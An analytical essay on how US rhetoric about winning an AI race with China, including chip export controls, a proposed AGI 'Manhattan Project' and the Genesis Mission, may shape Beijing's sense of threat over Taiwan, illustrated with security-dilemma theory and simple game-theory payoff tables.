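# US rhetoric of AI dominance and Beijing's perception of threat

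## What the dispute is about and why Taiwan is part of it

American officials and artificial intelligence (AI) companies often describe AI as a race against China that the United States has to win. President Donald Trump did so on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The reporter asked because Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down in an essay published the day before. In it, he also warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to the best chips.

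On 14 September a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the essay. In the English version published in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. 朱 and 王 (2026) reported the Chinese text for the state broadcaster in *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*. It is slightly milder, referring to spreading "threat narratives" where the translation has "fearmongering". Guo was not responding to Trump and did not mention Taiwan.

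People who study the rivalry disagree about how talk like Trump's affects Beijing. Some argue that it may convince Chinese leaders that they are running out of time to act, and so make them readier to use force while force can still help. Others argue that it deters those leaders by persuading them that a clash with the United States would fail or bring unacceptable losses. Both arguments hold only if the leaders take the talk at least half seriously. If they hear it as salesmanship for American voters and investors, it probably does little to frighten or deter them.

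### The terms

Several terms in this debate are vague, especially *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Here it means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, an analysis by two Washington researchers, call AGI "a loosely defined term" and require only human-level intelligence "across a range of tasks". A company could plausibly claim to meet this looser definition well before anyone meets the one used here. A foreign government that hears "we are close to AGI" has to guess which definition the company means, and the guess affects how much time the government thinks it has.

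*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state could build AGI, or even superintelligence, and gain little power over a rival that built its own a few months later. A technical lead therefore doesn't guarantee a *decisive advantage*, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals and keep them from catching up. No one knows whether any lead in AI would be that large, though much of the American rhetoric assumes it would.

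A *closing window* is the belief that acting is possible or easy now but will be impossible or difficult later. A government can act on this belief even if it is false. It might take *preventive action*, which means using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A forecast of the rival's future strength is enough to prompt this, even if the rival has done nothing hostile. *Deterrence* means keeping a rival from acting by convincing it that the act would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains.

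Deterrence depends on what a government expects to happen if it acts, while its sense that a window is closing depends on what it expects if it waits. A single US statement can change both expectations. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States would soon hold a decisive advantage, they would have reason to think that a war would go badly and that it would go worse in five years.

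### Who makes the chips

The AI race involves Taiwan because the hardware is made there. Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors called graphics processing units (GPUs). American firms, above all Nvidia, design nearly all of the most powerful ones. Nvidia contracts the manufacturing to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In August 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick described TSMC as the only company producing chips at the scale and precision that the leading AI models require, and wrote that Taiwan makes "virtually all" of the advanced semiconductors behind those models.

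"Virtually all" is a judgement rather than a count. TSMC's accounts show how much of its business comes from AI, but they break down sales by use and chip generation, not by plant. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* reports that the company sold $46.7 billion worth of chips in the third quarter of 2026, with 68% of that coming from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors. Smartphones accounted for another 21%.

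The United States has pushed TSMC to build in America, and the company has committed over $100 billion to new plants and a research centre there. Chip generations are named by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and more capable generations. TSMC's first Arizona plant opened in late 2024 and began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, including chips for Nvidia's GPUs. TSMC has finished building a second Arizona plant and is installing the equipment. On its results call in October 2026, the company said it expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than it first planned (张, *台积电法说会*). A third plant could contribute from 2028 at the earliest (周, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*).

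TSMC's Arizona plants are catching up with its plants in Taiwan, but those are also moving to more advanced chips. The second Arizona plant will add to TSMC's supply of 3-nanometre chips. In Taiwan, the company has been producing 2-nanometre chips in volume at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung since the last quarter of 2025, and it expects to double its yearly capacity for them in 2027. Over the next few years, TSMC also plans to add 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. About seven in ten of the new plants will therefore be in Taiwan, though plants differ in size.

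Packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory so that a data centre can use it, is a separate weakness. In August 2025, chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC has since brought forward some of the dates for its American plants, so that estimate looks slightly cautious but still broadly right. If Taiwan's plants had stopped in late 2026, Arizona could have kept making 4-nanometre chips, but it had no 3-nanometre line in production and, under the 2025 arrangements, could not have packaged the chips it made.

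### What China can buy

Beijing claims Taiwan, but Washington decides which of the island's best chips Chinese companies may have. The Biden administration cut China off from advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By August 2025 the Trump administration had relaxed some of those controls, changing which chips Nvidia could legally sell to Chinese customers. Restrictions on the most advanced chips were still in place in September 2026, when Amodei called for them to continue. Smugglers get some chips into China, but in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's view, too few to get around the restrictions.

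The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny China faced limited computing power, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, delayed a model because of the shortage. Chinese manufacturers make their own AI chips, but these lag in performance and are hard to produce in large numbers without the most advanced lithography machines (the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon). Even so, by September 2026 Chinese models were often cheaper to use than American ones and by some measures just as capable, according to the Los Angeles Times. This weakens the claim that export controls have already settled the race, and it should also make Chinese leaders less likely to conclude that they are hopelessly behind.

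For years analysts spoke of Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that China would not attack an island whose chip factories it also needed. If China cannot buy the most advanced chips from those factories, it has less to lose if an attack halts production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick build on this point to argue that Beijing could see its window for action shrinking as Arizona takes over more of the chip production.

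### What Beijing wants from Taiwan

Chips entered this dispute late. The Chinese Communist Party regards Taiwan as part of China and has staked part of its legitimacy on bringing the island under its rule. In May 2026, Guo asked Washington to end official exchanges with Taiwan, stop selling it arms, and stop sending "wrong signals" to supporters of independence, according to CGTN's *China urges US to honor leaders' consensus, opposes arms sales to Taiwan* (2026). Those demands concern sovereignty and weapons rather than chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who take the danger from the AI race more seriously than most, also expect political considerations to remain the main influence on Beijing's choices about the island.

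Beijing says it prefers "peaceful reunification" but has never ruled out force. Its efforts to persuade people in Taiwan are going poorly. In a June 2025 poll, about 6.4% of them supported eventual unification, according to the *Taiwan* chapter of the 2025 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. China courts the island's opposition parties and businesses while its forces hold drills around the coast.

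The Commission sorts out three dates that commentators tend to run together:

- 2027 is the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to public accounts of US intelligence, President Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be capable of a successful invasion by then.
- 2035 is the year by which Beijing aims to have basically completed the modernisation of its military.
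- 2049 is the centenary of the People's Republic and the target for "national rejuvenation", which in Xi's account requires solving the Taiwan question.

Only the 2049 goal includes unification. The 2027 goal sets a deadline for generals but does not commit Xi to do anything that year. A government can keep an army ready for decades without attacking, or attack before its army is ready if it thinks waiting would be worse. China has never publicly confirmed the 2027 order. Xi reportedly told President Joe Biden in November 2023 that he had no plan to invade in 2027 or in 2035.

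People in Washington tend to overlook the distinction. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in December 2025 that Xi wanted his forces ready by 2027, "so 2026 is an urgent year to build deterrence" (Taipei Times, 2025). His remark is about readiness and is a reasonable argument for arming Taiwan, but it also shows how easily Americans can treat a date for Chinese preparations as their own deadline.

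### Whether China plans to invade

In their annual threat assessment in March 2026, US intelligence agencies wrote that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) quotes the passage and lists some of the factors the agencies expect Beijing to weigh: the readiness of the PLA, politics in Taiwan, and whether the United States would intervene. AI is not among those it lists. The agencies also believed that Chinese officials saw a landing as carrying "a high risk of failure", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

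By the autumn, American concern about a near-term invasion had, if anything, eased. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters dispatch of 1 October, cites four unnamed people familiar with US thinking who described an invasion before 2028 as increasingly unlikely. They gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had slowed military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. Beijing also wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hoped would produce a friendlier government. One US official said "2028 becomes pretty sporty" if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party won again.

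These are anonymous accounts of estimates about a very closed leadership, so they call for some caution. They are still more useful than the 2027 date alone, because they describe a decision that Xi has not made and that depends on events. Since the decision has no fixed date, a new fear could bring it forward. Worries about talk of AI dominance depend on that possibility, but it does not follow that AI would be the fear that leads Xi to decide sooner.

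The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's next report, *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November and was more pessimistic. It found that the PLA had kept making steady progress toward readiness in 2027 despite the purges, according to 거츠 in *미 의회 보고서, 중국의 미국 교란 및 글로벌 확장 가속화를 경고(Ⅰ)*. This seems to conflict with what the officials told Reuters, but both accounts could be right, because shipyards can keep delivering landing vessels while investigators remove the officers who would command them.

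The Commission also judged that by 2028 Xi may have stronger forces and less confidence that political and economic pressure will work, which raises the risk of a quarantine or a blockade. Either could interrupt the world's supply of semiconductors without an invasion, so the finding that China has no plan to invade in 2027 addresses only part of the risk to that supply. The Commission called the next 24 months a key window for relations across the strait. Its chair, Randall Schriver, said it chose this period because of the 2027 readiness goal, Taiwan's local elections at the end of November 2026 and the 2028 presidential election, according to 聯合新聞網's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月*.

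## What American officials, advisers and AI companies have said

American statements about AI and China make four different claims, which people tend to quote as if they were one. The mildest is that the United States will lead in AI, and another is that the leader will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Some Americans argue that the federal government should run a crash programme to gain that advantage first, and many argue that Washington should hold China back.

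Chinese officials would learn something different from each of the four ideas. The claim that the United States wants to lead in AI tells them little, because most large countries want to lead in a promising industry. The claim that AI could bring a decisive advantage is about what the winner could do to the loser. A crash programme, if one existed, would show how much Washington was willing to spend on winning. Only holding China back involves acting against China.

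The speaker's authority also matters. A president can turn a statement into policy, an adviser to Congress can only recommend policy, and a chief executive can commit only their company.

### Leading the world

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Most of the plan is about helping companies. According to Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, fast-track AI infrastructure and discourage states from regulating AI. It also planned to get federal departments, especially the Pentagon, to buy more AI, but none of these measures pays anyone to build AGI.

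David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything an AI product needs, from chips to applications. In that outcome, China would lose customers and probably some influence over technical standards, but it could keep building its own systems. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". At that stage, "global dominance" was mostly a goal for exports. Nobody could tell this from the phrase alone, and a foreign official who read only the first line of the plan would get a much more alarming impression.

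The Pentagon's language is more martial. In a strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects, ranging from AI agents for battle management to chatbots for office staff. This is more than talk, because Hegseth can give the armed forces orders. But the strategy is mainly about quickly supplying the military with models that companies have already built. Chinese generals can learn something from it about the forces they might face in the next few years, but very little about who will build AGI.

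In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The Force is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in superintelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on the administration's talks with AI companies. Beijing could see the Force as a security programme because an intelligence chief runs it. The talks, by contrast, concerned a voluntary accord in which the companies had promised internal controls and outside auditors, though Trump still maintained that nobody could slow AI development.

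### A decisive advantage

The claim that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest comes mostly from advisers, executives and anonymous officials. Transformer describes how it spread in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Three ideas became popular together: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would stay dominant. The third idea depends heavily on the second, because a short lead could become permanent only if there were a sudden jump.

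The evidence that Biden's senior staff believed this is indirect. In January 2025, after a series of background conversations with them, Axios reporters wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The wording is the reporters' own, and they did not name the officials. Their account does fit what the administration did. WIRED credited much of the work behind the October 2022 chip controls to a small group of advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House technology advisers.

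People outside government make the claim more openly. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if the United States lets it build "powerful AI first". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Both men also saw a lead partly as something to bargain with.

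Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" is the closest a sitting president has come to the same claim, but it was an offhand answer to a reporter, and he could just as easily have meant markets as military power. The officials who seem to have been most convinced that AGI would be decisive served in the Biden administration and mostly said so only in background conversations. Public language became more forceful under Trump, although some of the people using it doubted that AGI was near. An analyst in Beijing who judged American beliefs by how forceful the speeches were would have got the two administrations roughly the wrong way round.

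### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most explicit call for a crash programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body. On 19 November 2024 it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. People in Washington take the Commission seriously, but it has no power to spend money or give orders.

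The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch multiyear authority, and money, to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that lets the government have its orders filled first. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, this would not let the government seize anyone's property, but it would put the government first in line for every GPU Nvidia sold, for the GPUs already in American data centres, and even for electrical transformers. The Commission attached no budget or plan to these sweeping powers, and Tong's Reuters report at the time, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that it gave no specific investment strategies.

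The Commission's definition of its goal was also muddled. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first half by matching an ordinary person, but to meet the second it would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best general at strategy, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. "Usurp" was probably a slip for "surpass", the word Commission analyst Luong (2026) used when restating the definition in *Two Loops*. A Chinese reader who took the original literally would conclude that the Commission wanted a state programme to build something far beyond what this debate usually calls AGI.

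Little in the rest of the Commission's report supported the idea. As far as Hyperdimensional could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in its nearly 800 pages, even though one chapter dealt at length with US-China competition in AI. Hyperdimensional guessed that some of the Commission's members or staff had inserted the recommendation as a trial balloon. It also considered the bomb a poor model, because AI might turn out to be more like electricity, which every modern weapon depends on but nobody would have set out to acquire through a secret laboratory. If both governments ran command economies for AGI, Hyperdimensional wasn't sure that the United States would win, because China can build power stations and data centres faster.

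An interview three months later supports part of that guess. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea himself. He had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks "along the way" but said he would rather the US government had the technology than China's.

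Kuiken explained that he made the comparison because the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both worked through contracts with industry, and he wanted AGI to work the same way. But people who hear "Manhattan Project" think of a secret programme to build the atomic bomb, which the United States used on an enemy city three weeks after the first test, and very few think of procurement. The Commission could have proposed the same contracts by asking for an Apollo programme, without bringing the bomb to mind.

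There is no sign that Congress created or funded the programme. At the time of the interview, lawmakers were busy with the budget and the commissioners were still distributing the report. Congressional committees have since worked on other AI problems, mainly keeping advanced chips from China and limiting the use of Chinese models in the United States.

The Commission itself also seems to have moved on from the idea of an AGI programme. Radio Free Asia (2026), in *美国会对华年度报告出炉*, summarised the Commission's 30 recommendations from November 2026. On AI, the Commission now wants independent security reviews before organisations use Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity that the United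 States needs. The summary doesn't mention an AGI programme. It may be incomplete, but a journalist would probably have included the programme if it were still the top recommendation.

Kuiken's own priorities have also changed. By August 2026 he was the Commission's vice chair, and he told Reuters that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*. The new worry was that China had factory and transport data that American companies could not get from the internet. Luong's paper, published in March, helps explain the shift. She argued that China was trying to win through widespread adoption and constant improvement of its models, and that the United States could keep the best models and still lose. If she is right, the United States would be mistaken to focus on a race to AGI.

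### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, a year after the Commission made its Manhattan Project comparison, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which set up the Genesis Mission and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". An executive order carries far more authority than a recommendation to Congress, so on paper this is the strongest American statement of its kind.

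The programme it created is much milder. It connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and data so that scientists can use AI in their research, and its official goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. After one year, 300 teams were working on 33 "challenge" projects, and commitments to AI tools and computing totalled $2.5 billion, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026), a friendly account of a prize-giving that relies on the department's own figures. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, talked there about fusion power and programmable biology.

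A government racing to build AGI would need to gather an enormous number of chips in a few places, hire or take over the best research teams, and devote them all to one system. Genesis spreads its resources over dozens of scientific problems. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, and the mission's entire computing commitment is less than 1% of that. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. If anything in the United States resembles a crash programme for AGI, it is the companies' spending, which began without a presidential order.

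The mission is also now described as more ambitious than it is. The same account credits it with "superintelligence tools" and a doctoral fellowship that trains students in "superintelligence". Superintelligence does not exist yet, so the word can only mean AI here. This makes American statements from late 2026 hard to interpret. When officials promise to lead in superintelligence, they may be predicting a machine more intelligent than any person, or just using the administration's new word for the software industry.

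### Holding China back

Washington has acted on the fourth claim for longer than on the others. The Biden administration used chips as a chokepoint to slow China down, and Trump's Action Plan likewise proposed to deny advanced computing power to America's adversaries. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was blunter. Its report said that the United States and its allies "still control the key chokepoints" that will decide whether China can achieve durable leadership in AI, and complained that Washington was not making full use of them.

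Supporters of the controls cite figures to show their effect. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the Commission's 2026 report also attributed the gap in computing power mainly to American export restrictions. In Washington these figures are evidence that the policy works, but for Chinese officials they come close to an admission that the gap is deliberate and that some Americans want it to grow.

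Amodei's essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, combines this claim with an argument for restraint. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. *Rival AI labs converge on a slowdown, Washington balks*, a newsletter roundup (Linford, 2026), reported that the leaders of OpenAI and xAI backed the call and the White House dismissed the alarm as overblown. Because Amodei also wanted to keep the chip restrictions, his proposal could look to Beijing like a plan to slow down while keeping the US ahead. But he runs one company and had just failed to persuade the president, so the proposal hardly represented US policy.

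Trump's officials don't all agree that China should go without American chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own, and Nvidia called the controls "misguided". Congress has mostly favoured tighter controls. In November 2026, a scandal over Nvidia's links to a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China set off a bipartisan push for tighter rules in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress that month, but the change of party may not matter much on this issue.

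### Who promoted the race, and what they wanted

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in government money to keep up. The Chinese project probably didn't exist, and one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman's warning came seven years before the Commission proposed an American Manhattan Project.

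Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said "we have to dominate". The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in this period. The speakers had money at stake, but this doesn't show that their speeches won the contracts, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

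Other companies cited competition with China to argue for lighter regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, using it to support every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

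Anthropic cites the fear of China to argue for tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia cites it to argue for selling more chips abroad. The fear can't support both policies equally well, so this is good evidence that the argument can be adapted to different ends. But it also suggests that no single lobby invented the argument.

Several people who made these arguments later joined the government or had worked with people who did. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Karp, sat on the Commission in 2024 and publicly argued for its AGI programme. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that he pointed to rapid Chinese progress towards AGI and warned of a shift in global power. He is now an under secretary of state. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, was formerly a managing director at Scale AI.

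Transformer also has a stake in this argument, which it discloses. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's view of AGI, and the article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author and its editor helped write. The authors think the race narrative is dangerous, and they chose examples that fit this view. Still, most of those examples are public statements that anyone can check, and the article also criticizes its funder's side.

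### Whether the competition is real

The people warning about China may still be right, since a lobbyist can have a financial reason for saying something true. Schriver, the Commission's chair, said in its press release *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026) that the competition "carries real stakes for our security and our economy", and a fair amount of evidence supports that.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Luong reports that in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one widely used index and cost a quarter as much to run. The committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers had extracted from American models. Even if that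 is correct, American companies are still losing customers to these models.

In *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, Stan (2026) reports the Commission's finding that the PLA wants the best American hardware for its own AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Chinese industrial policy at every level from chips to applications, aimed at making China the global leader in AI by 2030. RAND expects China to remain at least a close second to the United States.

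All of this supports the claim that China is competing for markets, influence and military strength, but it is much weaker evidence of a race to AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, doesn't mention AGI. In its latest five-year plan, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the Chinese term can simply mean AI with many uses. Beijing also hasn't gathered its scarce chips in one place, which a serious state AGI programme would almost certainly require.

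Beijing also does not fully control its own AI industry. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) notes that practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI mentions the 2030 target, usually as proof of a master plan. He finds fierce competition inside China, with about 5,100 AI firms cutting prices until nobody makes money and provinces backing rival companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, though their firms have a fraction of the money their American competitors have.

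Luong leaves open whether China focuses on cheap, widely used AI by preference or because it is short of chips, and so whether it would race to AGI if it could. If the shortage is the reason, the lack of a Chinese AGI programme is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, and defenders of the controls can fairly say that the controls are working. If it is a preference, the United States has spent years trying to win a race to AGI that the Chinese government never entered. Kuiken advises assuming that China may be further ahead than it looks. That is a reasonable rule for someone who fears being taken by surprise, but it doesn't answer the question, and evidence that China isn't racing can never count against it.

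## The security dilemma and self-fulfilling fear

Chinese planners could just as easily apply Kuiken's rule to the United States. If they assume the Americans may be further ahead than they look, they should speed up their own work, which would confirm some Americans' fears of a Chinese AGI programme. This could happen even if neither government wanted to attack the other, a situation political scientists call a *security dilemma*.

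John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no authority above them can never be sure that others will leave them alone, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less safe and gather power too. Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government may know that its own intentions are peaceful, but its rivals have to judge them from its weapons and speeches. Even if they trust its present leaders, they have to consider that later ones may be hostile.

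An *arms race* is a pattern of behaviour in which two sides compete to build up their forces. People often confuse it with a security dilemma, but a country planning a conquest and a country planning to resist it can run an arms race without misunderstanding each other. A *spiral* can develop within a security dilemma when each side responds to the other's defensive steps as if they were hostile, though rivals can also live with the dilemma for decades without spiralling. In a plain conflict of aims, the two sides understand each other correctly and want incompatible things. Reassurance might stop a spiral, but it does little for a country whose neighbour really wants its territory.

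### Telling attack from defence

According to Jervis, a security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence and when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, and it is worst when both are true. If defence is easier, a state can protect itself without posing much threat to others and can wait to see what its rivals do, but waiting is dangerous if attack is easier. If offensive and defensive preparations look different, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by investing only in defences, such as fortresses.

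Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help its engineers fix them or help an intruder exploit them, and the same model may be on sale to any company. Hegseth's Pentagon strategy relies on models that companies have already built, so a foreign analyst can't tell what a data centre is for by looking at it.

AI is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. They expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead, which could lead them into a war that each expects to win. Sarah Kreps, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*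 (2025), argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. If she is right, talk about who is ahead can do the most damage while nobody can measure the lead.

Whether AI favours attack is an open question. Some analysts worry that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence, and so cancel out the rival's nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even schemes designed by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

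Jervis gives the First World War as an example of such a mistake. European leaders believed before 1914 that attack had the advantage, so they rushed to mobilise, but the trenches showed that defence had it. American claims that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest imply that attack has the advantage. Chinese officials who believed those claims would think they were in Jervis's worst case, even if they were not.

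### A race with numbers

A small example shows how talk alone could change a decision. Suppose two countries must each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and represent how much a country values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, because they avoid the expense and danger of a race. The worst outcome for either is to hold back alone. Suppose a country's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If the rival races with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only while *p* is below one third.

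Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance that the United States will race at 0.2. Holding back is worth 3.2 to them and racing 2.8, so they hold back. Then they hear a few months of speeches about dominance and a Manhattan Project, and raise their estimate to 0.4. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. The Americans may not have bought any extra chips, and their speeches may have been meant for their own voters, but once they see that Beijing is racing, their best choice is to race as well.

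Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis also used. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who expects another to leave and chase a hare is better off doing the same.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the table becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing is then worth 4.4, against 3.2 for not racing, when *p* is 0.2, and 3.8 against 2.4 when *p* is 0.4. Because racing is worth more at every value of *p*, Chinese leaders would race whatever they thought the Americans were going to do, and speeches about American intentions would not affect their decision.

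Much of the argument about dominance rhetoric is about which of these tables is right. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that people who favour racing commonly claim China would race anyway. If so, the rhetoric doesn't provoke China into racing. But companies' rush to build AI doesn't prove that claim. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people building AI very fast is different from a situation in which going fast is anyone's best selfish move.

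Rhetoric can also change the payoffs in the table. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about what the loser would suffer, and is little evidence of whether the Americans will race. If Chinese leaders believed it, they might rate holding back alone at −5 rather than 0. They would then hold back only while *p* was below one eighth, so their original estimate of 0.2, which previously kept them from racing, would now lead them to race. Claiming a decisive advantage is therefore more dangerous than announcing a new programme, because it lowers the level of suspicion needed for a race.

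### Two models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents one fuller version of this example. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first.

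A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the gain is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, where both can safely go slowly, but only if each expects the other to. In every version of the model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best to accelerate too.

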